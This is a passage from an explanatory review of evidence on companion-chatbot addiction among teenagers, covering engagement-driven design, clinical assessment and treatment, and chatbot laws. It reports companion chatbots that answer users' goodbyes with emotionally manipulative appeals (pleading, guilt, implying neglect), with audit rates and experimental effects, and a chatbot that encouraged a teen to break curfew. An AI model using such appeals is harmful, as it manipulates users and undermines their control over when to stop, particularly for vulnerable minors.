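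A slot machine's long-run payout rate is also fixed in advance, whereas Beth can get more of the replies she wants by rewriting the character's description or telling him what she wants to hear. Shen and colleagues themselves found, under the label "AI Genie", that users get exactly what they want with hardly any effort, which is close to the opposite of how a slot machine works.

Good replies are also common. On CHAI, 84% of the replies that users rated received the top score of four stars, and under 2% received one star. Rewards this frequent are more predictable than a slot machine's payouts. However, people who rate replies may be unusual, and a four-star reply isn't necessarily thrilling.

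The CHAI experiment offers a little more evidence about regeneration. All three scoring models reduced requests for a different reply, and more users came back. If the gamble of regenerating replies were what kept people on the app, we might expect fewer users to come back when they regenerated less.

The scoring made replies both better on average and more predictable. For example, if reply quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the app always picks the best of four, average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.16. Users may have come back because the replies were better, even if the added predictability made them less likely to return.

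To test the effect of variability alone, researchers would have to keep the average quality of replies the same across groups. They could give one group replies that are always fairly good, a second group a random mix of excellent and mediocre replies, and a third the same mix in strict alternation. If the second group used the app most, and was slowest to give up once all the replies became mediocre, unpredictability would be sustaining their use. To link this to compulsive use, researchers would also need to find that people in the second group more often broke the time limits they had set themselves.

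Users' accounts don't settle the question. One person in Shen and colleagues' study blamed the unmatched variety of new responses for a compulsive habit of asking questions, but variety can attract people even when they expect it. Users can also regenerate replies to resist a chatbot. One of Hiniker and colleagues' interviewees sometimes regenerated replies to get rid of pleas such as "Don't abandon me", then felt bad for erasing what her companion had said.

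### Agreeable replies

In its headline about Shen and colleagues' study, UBC said that chatbot addiction "might be by design". In the study, the researchers counted the features people mentioned when describing their own trouble. Agreeableness came up in 13 entries, emotional manipulation in 11 and instant feedback in two. One person with low self-esteem had become hooked on endless compliments. These accounts are believable, but people can be wrong about why they do things, and contented users might praise the same features.

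*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, examined how 15 aspects of design affected participants' use of chatbots. The groups differed significantly only on validation. That fits the Reddit accounts, but 15 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive 54% of the time. Without a correction for the number of tests, a single significant result is therefore weak evidence.

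The closest experimental evidence is Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, which can't separate the effect of agreement from that of warmth.

Good advice can also bring people back to a chatbot. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a young man had several conversations with a character called Psychologist about a girl he liked, then relied on it for further guidance. He might have relied on a sensible relative in the same way. Researchers could test whether agreement itself brings people back by giving them equally warm and helpful chatbots that differ only in how readily they agree.

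A chatbot's excessive agreement can do harm without making anyone dependent. A participant in Hiniker and colleagues' study told her AI boyfriend that she gave up on things easily. The chatbot described this as a strength, and she came to see it that way.

### Notifications and streaks

A message from a character may be harder to ignore than a shop's notification because leaving it unanswered can feel rude. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that expressed needs. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Interviewees felt pressure to comfort the companion and to stay in the relationship or return to it. One participant's companion sometimes messaged first.

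These interviews show that some people feel obliged to come back. They can't show how many sessions notifications cause, because someone who opens the app after a notification might have opened it anyway. A company could find out by withholding notifications on randomly chosen days. Notifications wouldn't explain Dan's problem if he opens the app at one in the morning without receiving one.

Some apps also reward regular visits. Joshi and colleagues describe Replika's streaks, which give users a reward for logging in every day for a week. Users can spend these rewards on clothes for their Replika or furniture for its room. Unlike a slot machine player, a Replika user knows exactly what she has to do to get the reward and when she will get it. But she can lose her streak if she misses a day.

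Joshi and colleagues list 37 "dark patterns", designs that manipulate or deceive users. They built the list mainly from earlier research on other technologies and describe the effects on chatbot users as hypothetical. They also say game-like features aren't always harmful. The list is useful for deciding what to test.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an argument about people who use chatbots for mental health support, reports that many participants recognized that the design had shaped their use in ways they didn't endorse. This is more telling than a complaint about one feature because it suggests a conflict between what people did and what they wanted, but it doesn't show which part of the design was responsible.

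### When users say goodbye

The best-tested obstacle to leaving is the chatbot's reply to a farewell. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how often six companion apps try to keep people from leaving. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, and two people judged each reply.

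PolyBuzz answered with an emotionally manipulative message 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and CHAI 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The widely quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it gives 31%. About 8% of all replies from the five apps other than Flourish implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot. Joshi and colleagues mistakenly give this figure as 21%, which is the share among manipulative replies only.

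The audit doesn't show that companies wrote or intended these appeals. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character may plead because of how its description is written. One person in Shen and colleagues' study had fallen for a recommended character named "Clingy GF". De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the appeals come from training, come from instructions or were unplanned.

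Their main experiment tested whether the appeals work. In it, 1,161 American adults, with an average age of 42, chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot named Jessie. The software then told them to choose a farewell, and Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five appeals. Participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

The table combines these results with those from the audit. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 adults read a farewell and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

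| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something still to say | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
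| Says it needs the user | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five appeals kept people in the chat longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's headline result, that appeals increased engagement "by up to 14×", is correct but makes the effect sound larger than it was, because people who got a neutral reply sent almost no messages. The most effective appeal added fewer than four messages and about 80 seconds.

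Much of this extra engagement came from people who were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had written back after an appeal. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. The replies counted as engagement included "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", which one person wrote after being told that Jessie existed only for them.

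The hint worked through curiosity. It didn't make people expect to enjoy the conversation more, and it worked as well after five minutes of chatting as after 15, so it doesn't seem to require a bond. Grabbing an arm or pleading considerably increased people's wish to stop using the app, but the hint didn't, so a company that looked only at these results would choose the hint.

The experiment has two important limits. Participants said goodbye because the software told them to, so some may not have wanted to leave yet, and none had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes. An appeal to guilt might work much better on Ana, who has loved the same character for months, and the interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* suggest that it sometimes does.

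De Freitas and colleagues suggest adolescents as a group for future research. Hiniker and colleagues give an example of what teenagers might encounter. When a user worried about getting into trouble for missing a nine o'clock curfew, a romantic companion chatbot replied that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt.

### Buttons that make leaving harder

Some obstacles to leaving are in the app's interface rather than the conversation. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes a companion app, Cute AI, that shows users a plea to stay with two choices, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". ChatGPT is milder and sometimes suggests a break after a long session, but Joshi and colleagues point out that it shows "keep chatting" as a large black button and the other option, "This was helpful", as small text.

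Character.AI's message to people deleting their accounts warned that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared". Shen and colleagues quote one user who found this "weirdly manipulative" and thought it would make upset children change their minds about leaving. A warning that deletion is permanent is useful to someone who has written stories there for a year, but the mention of love adds no information and seems intended only to make leaving painful.

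A company could measure the message's effect by showing a plain version to a random half of the users who start to delete their accounts, then comparing how many in each group finish. The wording may hardly matter for Beth, though, because she removes the app from her phone. That usually leaves the account in place, so she never sees the message, and her chatbot boyfriend and all their old conversations are still there whenever she reinstalls the app.

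### From longer chats to dependence

The table ranks the features by the best evidence for each. The top rank requires evidence that a feature affects dependence itself, and no feature clearly has that evidence.

| Feature | Rank | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, agreeable replies | Closest to an effect on dependence | Slightly more reliance in a month-long trial, but warmth and agreement rose together |
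| Training on engagement | Effect on engagement shown | 30% more users active on day 30 at CHAI |
| Appeals at goodbye | Effect on engagement shown | Up to about 80 extra seconds in an experiment |
| Instant replies | Effect on engagement shown | Conversations 3% shorter with a one-second delay |
| Messages from the character | Reported by users | Interviews about feeling obliged to return |
| Account-deletion message | Reported by users | A complaint on Reddit |
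| Regeneration and unpredictable replies | Only proposed | Comparison with slot machines, and some evidence against it |
| Streaks and teasers | Only proposed | Comparison with games and social media |

Longer use is poor evidence of dependence because one can change without the other. In Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, people assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for longer than those assigned text, but the researchers detected no significant effect of the assigned version on emotional dependence or problematic use.

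Two measures of engagement, conversation length and return visits, don't always rise together. At CHAI, the scoring model that increased conversation length the most gave the smallest improvement in retention. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of logs from an older chatbot called Zo, found that people whose sessions were very long on average had fewer sessions. This may be partly a statistical artefact, since someone who has one very long session and never returns will have a very high average. But if a long chat doesn't reliably predict another visit, it can hardly be used to diagnose an addiction.

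Following people for longer doesn't solve the problem by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more intensively at first tended, about a year later, to use them more for companionship and to confide in them more. They call these dynamics "reinforcing". An engagement loop would produce this pattern, but so would a stable liking for chatbots.

Longer sessions can harm even teenagers who aren't dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI has said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, 404 Media reports, so a teenager could get worse advice at the end of a three-hour chat than at the beginning.

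Appeals at goodbye deserve the most attention from researchers because they come when a user has said she wants to stop. Staying another minute once is trivial, but if Dan wrote every night that he was going to sleep and a hint from the chatbot regularly kept him up another hour, the appeals would be contributing to his impaired control. A company could test this without putting more pressure on anyone by removing the appeals for a random half of the users who already receive them. It could ask users in both halves each evening when they want to stop, then compare how often each half stops on time over the next few months.

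## What the word addiction changes in care, law and product rules

Dan's parents can't put off getting help until a company runs that experiment. If they take him to a doctor next week, calling his problem an addiction could affect what the doctor asks, treats and writes on the form. Lawmakers have more freedom because they can restrict a chatbot feature without deciding whether any of its users are ill.

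### What a diagnosis opens

A recognized diagnosis puts pressure on health services to provide care. The need to treat gaming disorder became apparent once ICD-11 had recognized it, according to Bore, Nilsson and colleagues (2024) in *Effectiveness and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy and Family Therapy*. *Adolescents’ experiences of psychological treatment for gaming disorder* reports that supporters of the diagnosis also say it encourages research. That benefit has been slow to arrive, since little is known about who seeks treatment or what care they need, according to the same paper.

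A diagnosis also affects who pays for treatment. American insurers usually cover it only when a clinician enters a code for a recognized condition, and compulsive chatbot use has no code of its own. If Dan has insomnia or depression, his doctor can treat him under that diagnosis and help him with the chatbot at the same time. A teenager whose only problem is that she can't stop chatting has a weaker claim to coverage, so she would gain the most from a new diagnosis.

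### What the label can hide

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who withdrew from other people, became secretive and came to spend most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. On many questionnaires this would look like addiction. But he also believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission, and he avoided drinking water for fear of dissolving the messages. His doctors had already diagnosed psychosis. A clinic that treated only his screen use would have missed the psychosis, which was the more dangerous illness.

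Depression and anxiety are much more common than psychosis and just as easy to overlook. Esther Rincón, a researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), says patients rarely come in complaining of an Instagram addiction. They usually come about something else, such as anxiety or depression, and the trouble with their phone emerges later. So a clinician can also make the opposite mistake and treat a girl's depression for months without learning that she talks to a chatbot until four every morning.

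The word addiction also suggests abstinence as the remedy. For a boy whose father humiliates him every evening, the chatbot may be the only source of kind words at home, and taking it away would leave him alone with his father. Namvarpour and colleagues warn designers not to assume that every teenager has a reliable parent or can easily find other support, and the warning applies to doctors too.

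### What treatment trials support

The best-supported treatment for gaming disorder is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* (Nagata, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) combined 51 reviews and found that CBT seems to work best as part of a programme that also addresses motivation and emotional skills. Such programmes often involve parents, which may help teenagers stay in treatment. Drugs had modest effects, apparently because they relieved other conditions such as depression or inattention.

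The evidence for treatment is weaker than the number of reviews suggests. Arvidson, Hofstedt and Söderpalm Gordh (2025), in *A flexible module-based cognitive behavioral therapy for gaming disorder*, count only a handful of randomized trials. One review in the overview, on internet addiction, reported an average benefit of 1.79 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a talking therapy, and found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Trials often stop within three months. They also measure hours of play more consistently than school results or friendships, though a teenager could play less and still fail the school year.

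*Cognitive Behavioral Therapy vs Media Literacy for Prevention of Gaming Disorder* (Lindenberg, Kewitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a large German trial that avoided some of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 1,793 pupils, averaging 13 years old, to one of two school courses of four 90-minute sessions. One course used CBT, and the other taught media literacy, including privacy settings and the risks and benefits of games. A year later, the two groups' symptom scores did not differ significantly.

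The CBT course did better among the 205 pupils at high risk. Their average score fell from 23.7 to 14.7 after CBT and from 23.7 to 17.7 after media literacy, so six of the nine points can't be credited to CBT itself. Pupils chosen for high scores tend to score lower the next time anyway, partly because some were having a bad week the first time. This is a good reason to distrust improvement figures from any clinic that reports only on its own patients.

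The advantage also took time to appear. Just after the courses, the high-risk pupils who had taken CBT scored slightly higher than the others (20.3 against 18.5), so ending the trial then might have led researchers to recommend the wrong course.

Pupils with at least two symptoms counted as high risk, while a DSM-5 diagnosis of gaming disorder requires five. Schools can therefore help some teenagers before anyone diagnoses them, but the schools need a way to find these teenagers.

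None of these trials was about companion chatbots, and Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment for problematic chatbot use. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with digital addictions*, plan a trial in which a chatbot is the treatment, but the addictions it lists are to gaming and social media. Lessons in handling urges might well help Dan, but they would help Ana less, because she would be grieving if she lost her chatbot boyfriend.

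### An assessment that works without the label

A clinician can find out most of what matters without deciding whether the problem is an addiction. She should see the teenager alone for part of the visit, because he may not mention abuse or a romantic role-play in front of his parents. She needs to ask first about suicidal thoughts and strange beliefs, since either would change the plan. The table lists what she might ask next.

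| What to find out | What to ask | What the answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What was happening just before you last opened the app? What do you get there that you don't get elsewhere? | Loneliness, fear at home and love of stories call for different help |
| Control | When did you last decide to stop or cut down, and what happened next? | Repeated failures are a reason to work on limits and urges |
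| Impairment | What has happened to your sleep, marks and friendships since you started? | Serious losses make help urgent, whatever the cause |
| Effect of a break | What was it like the last time you went several days without it? | Relief, boredom, grief and panic point to different problems |

These questions are not a validated test, but they ask the teenager to describe events rather than give ratings, so vague answers are easy to follow up. School records can confirm some of what the teenager says.

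If the teenager has never gone without the app, he and the clinician could plan a week-long break. They should choose an ordinary week without exams, and he should keep his account so he doesn't lose his characters. Each day he would note his sleep, his mood and how often he wanted to chat. If the chatbot is his main source of comfort, the clinician should find a person he can call before the break starts.

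One good week without the app proves little. Suppose Beth alternates weeks with and without it for six weeks, and in each of the three pairs she sleeps better in the week without it. If the app made no difference to her sleep, that would still happen by chance one time in eight. But the result might be enough to persuade her, and the decision about what to do is hers.

### What calling oneself addicted does

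People who say they are addicted to an app often don't have symptoms of addiction. In Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood's survey of 380 American Instagram users, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction (Nature Asia, *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction*, 2025). The gap partly reflects loose use of the word, since people also say they are addicted to foods such as toast. Only 5% substantially agreed that they were addicted, which is much closer to the 2% with symptoms.

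News reports may encourage people to call social media use an addiction. Anderson and Wood found that, over three years, 4,383 American news articles used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 used "social media habit".

A follow-up experiment with another 824 adults tested whether the word itself has effects. According to Science Media Centre Spain, one group first reflected on their addiction to Instagram, while the other went straight to the questions. Those who had reflected felt less in control of their use and blamed themselves more. They also blamed the platform more, according to Nature Asia.

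Feeling less in control is worrying, because a teenager who believes she has no control may stop trying. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "addiction". Thinking about any bad habit for five minutes might make people feel less in control of it, so a better comparison group would have reflected on their Instagram "habit". Participants also answered the questions straight after reflecting, so the study doesn't show whether the feeling lasted or whether anyone later used the app more.

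Participants in the first survey were 44 on average, and most had no serious problem. Someone like Dan might be right to feel less in control, and that feeling could lead him to ask for help. Researchers could test this by giving teenagers who want to cut down the same advice, under a heading about addiction for some and about habit for others, and checking a month later who had cut down.

### How other people answer

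*You Need to Drop the App* (Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues, 2026) examined 973 comment threads under 144 Reddit posts by teenagers who felt they relied too much on Character.AI. Most replies offered information or emotional support, though some were dismissive or mocking.

The kind of support varied with how the teenager described the problem. Posts about withdrawal or excessive use tended to get advice and practical strategies, while posts about relapse more often got reassurance and praise. Both responses seem sensible, since someone who has just gone back to the app after a month probably knows how to delete it and may mainly need encouragement to try again.

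These threads can't show how the word "addiction" affects readers, because teenagers who wrote about relapse may also have sounded more upset or asked for comfort, and readers would have responded to that. An experiment could test the word's effect by showing people two versions of the same post, one with "I'm addicted" and the other with "I keep going back."

*Who is Responsible for Teens' AI Companion Overreliance?* (Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues, 2026) found that readers who discussed responsibility often assigned it to parents and companies instead of the teenagers. So teenagers who admit dependence aren't necessarily blamed for it. Readers disagreed about whether restrictions would take too much freedom from teenagers.

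### Laws that name dependence and laws that don't

Sixteen American states had passed laws on chatbots by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). Several states modelled their proposals on SB 243, which California passed in 2025. It requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. For minors, it bans sexually explicit material and requires break reminders every three hours. Companies can follow these rules without knowing whether any user is addicted.

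Some proposed measures require companies to judge whether users are dependent. SB 796, the Virginia bill that prompted the JCOTS study, would have made large operators identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risk to them. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human interaction, which included a similar duty to assess users' dependence and intervene in cases of addiction. The draft also restricted features directly, calling for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and prohibiting companion services from obstructing users who want to leave.

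Software that judged dependence from users' chats would raise many false alarms, just as screening a school would. SB 796 applied to operators with at least 500,000 monthly users. For an operator with exactly that many, under the school example's assumptions (2% dependent, 90% accuracy), the software would correctly flag 9,000 users and wrongly flag 49,000. The company would also have to analyse everyone's most private conversations.

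JCOTS recommends regulating design features and applying the rules to all chatbots, not only those sold as companions. The broad scope is sensible because a narrow definition would leave out the many teenagers who confide in ChatGPT. JCOTS proposes break reminders every two hours, an easy exit, and default versions that flatter users less and don't act like people. Minors' accounts would keep no data between chats unless a parent changed the setting.

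The commission admits that there is little evidence that any feature causes harm across the population. It argues for acting anyway, because waiting for proof about social media allowed harm to accumulate for years. That argument is fair for rules that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, but weaker for rules that would take away something many teenagers value.

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. The House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require break reminders for minors after three hours. The GUARD Act, which had only been introduced, would bar minors from AI companions. The SAFE BOTs Act would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, which could supply some of the missing evidence, but it would not fund treatment.

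### Addictive design in court

Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for addictive design, although neither diagnostic manual recognizes social media addiction. JCOTS reports that Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design in a California case. A separate case in New Mexico ended in a $375 million verdict against Meta, but for misleading the public about safety.

A civil court generally decides whether a company's conduct probably harmed the people who sued. It doesn't have to decide whether their condition belongs in a psychiatric diagnostic manual, and its verdict is not evidence that the condition does. A finding about social media also doesn't settle anything about chatbots, which have different features.

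In January 2026, Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI, alleging that the product used addictive design loops to hook minors. To win on that claim, the state may need better evidence than a chatbot's similarity to a slot machine.

Chatbot laws could also face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. American lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. If they do, a rule about the size of an exit button will probably be easier to defend than a rule about what a character may say when a user says goodbye.

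### Which rules the evidence supports

Namvarpour and colleagues offer designers four principles under the name CARE:

- *Comprehensive needs.* Designers should expect teenagers to bring loneliness and distress to a product sold as entertainment, and should involve teenagers and mental health experts from the start.
- *Attachment-awareness.* A chatbot shouldn't answer a teenager's attempt at closeness with a stock refusal, which could make an isolated person feel more so.
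- *Respectful empathy.* It should be supportive while staying honest that it is a machine, for example by pointing out that the user kept working on a hard assignment.
- *Ease of exit.* Conversations should have natural stopping points, and users should be able to save their place and set their own limits.

The researchers found their evidence by looking for signs of addiction, but a company could adopt all four principles without diagnosing anyone. They haven't tested the principles on users. For the principle about exit, they draw on evidence from games, where players were less frustrated if they could save their progress before leaving.

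CARE and the Virginia proposals conflict over memory. Namvarpour and colleagues want chatbots to follow up on what users have told them, because it makes people feel valued. JCOTS would turn off memory between chats for minors by default. The trials in adults support CARE, since memory made little difference to how people felt about the chatbot. Privacy may still be a good reason to limit memory.

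The table compares the main rules by the evidence that they would reduce dependence. Almost all of that evidence comes from adults.

| Rule | Evidence that it would reduce dependence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No pleas or obstacles when a user leaves | Indirect but the most relevant: pleas kept people chatting after they had said goodbye | Almost none for users |
| Less warmth and flattery by default | Some: warmer models slightly raised reliance | Many people like warmth, and some may need it |
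| Limits on unpredictable rewards | Weak: mostly a comparison with slot machines | Every chatbot's replies vary |
| No memory between chats | Weak: memory had little effect in two trials | Users have to explain painful things again |
| Break reminders after two or three hours | Weak: a reminder comes too late for short nightly use | Interrupts people who have no problem |
| Detecting dependent users | Weak: even the questionnaires are in early stages of validation | False alarms and loss of privacy |

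Break reminders are the most popular of these rules and among the least promising. Carla, who writes for four hours and is fine, would see one, but Dan, who chats for an hour starting at one in the morning, would not. A reminder at a time he chose would suit him better and fit CARE's proposal for personal limits.

JCOTS prioritizes different features. Its list of harms links unpredictable rewards, but not flattery, to "emotional dependency or addiction", although the evidence for flattery is slightly better. The list also makes this link for obstacles to leaving, and JCOTS's proposal for an easy exit is well supported.

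Laws could also help researchers learn which rules work. Virginia's proposals would require companies to report dangerous incidents and to submit a yearly summary of users' complaints. Those reports would reveal crises but not ordinary failures to stop chatting. To measure those, a state could require companies to let users set a bedtime and to publish how often minors chat past it with and without a given feature.
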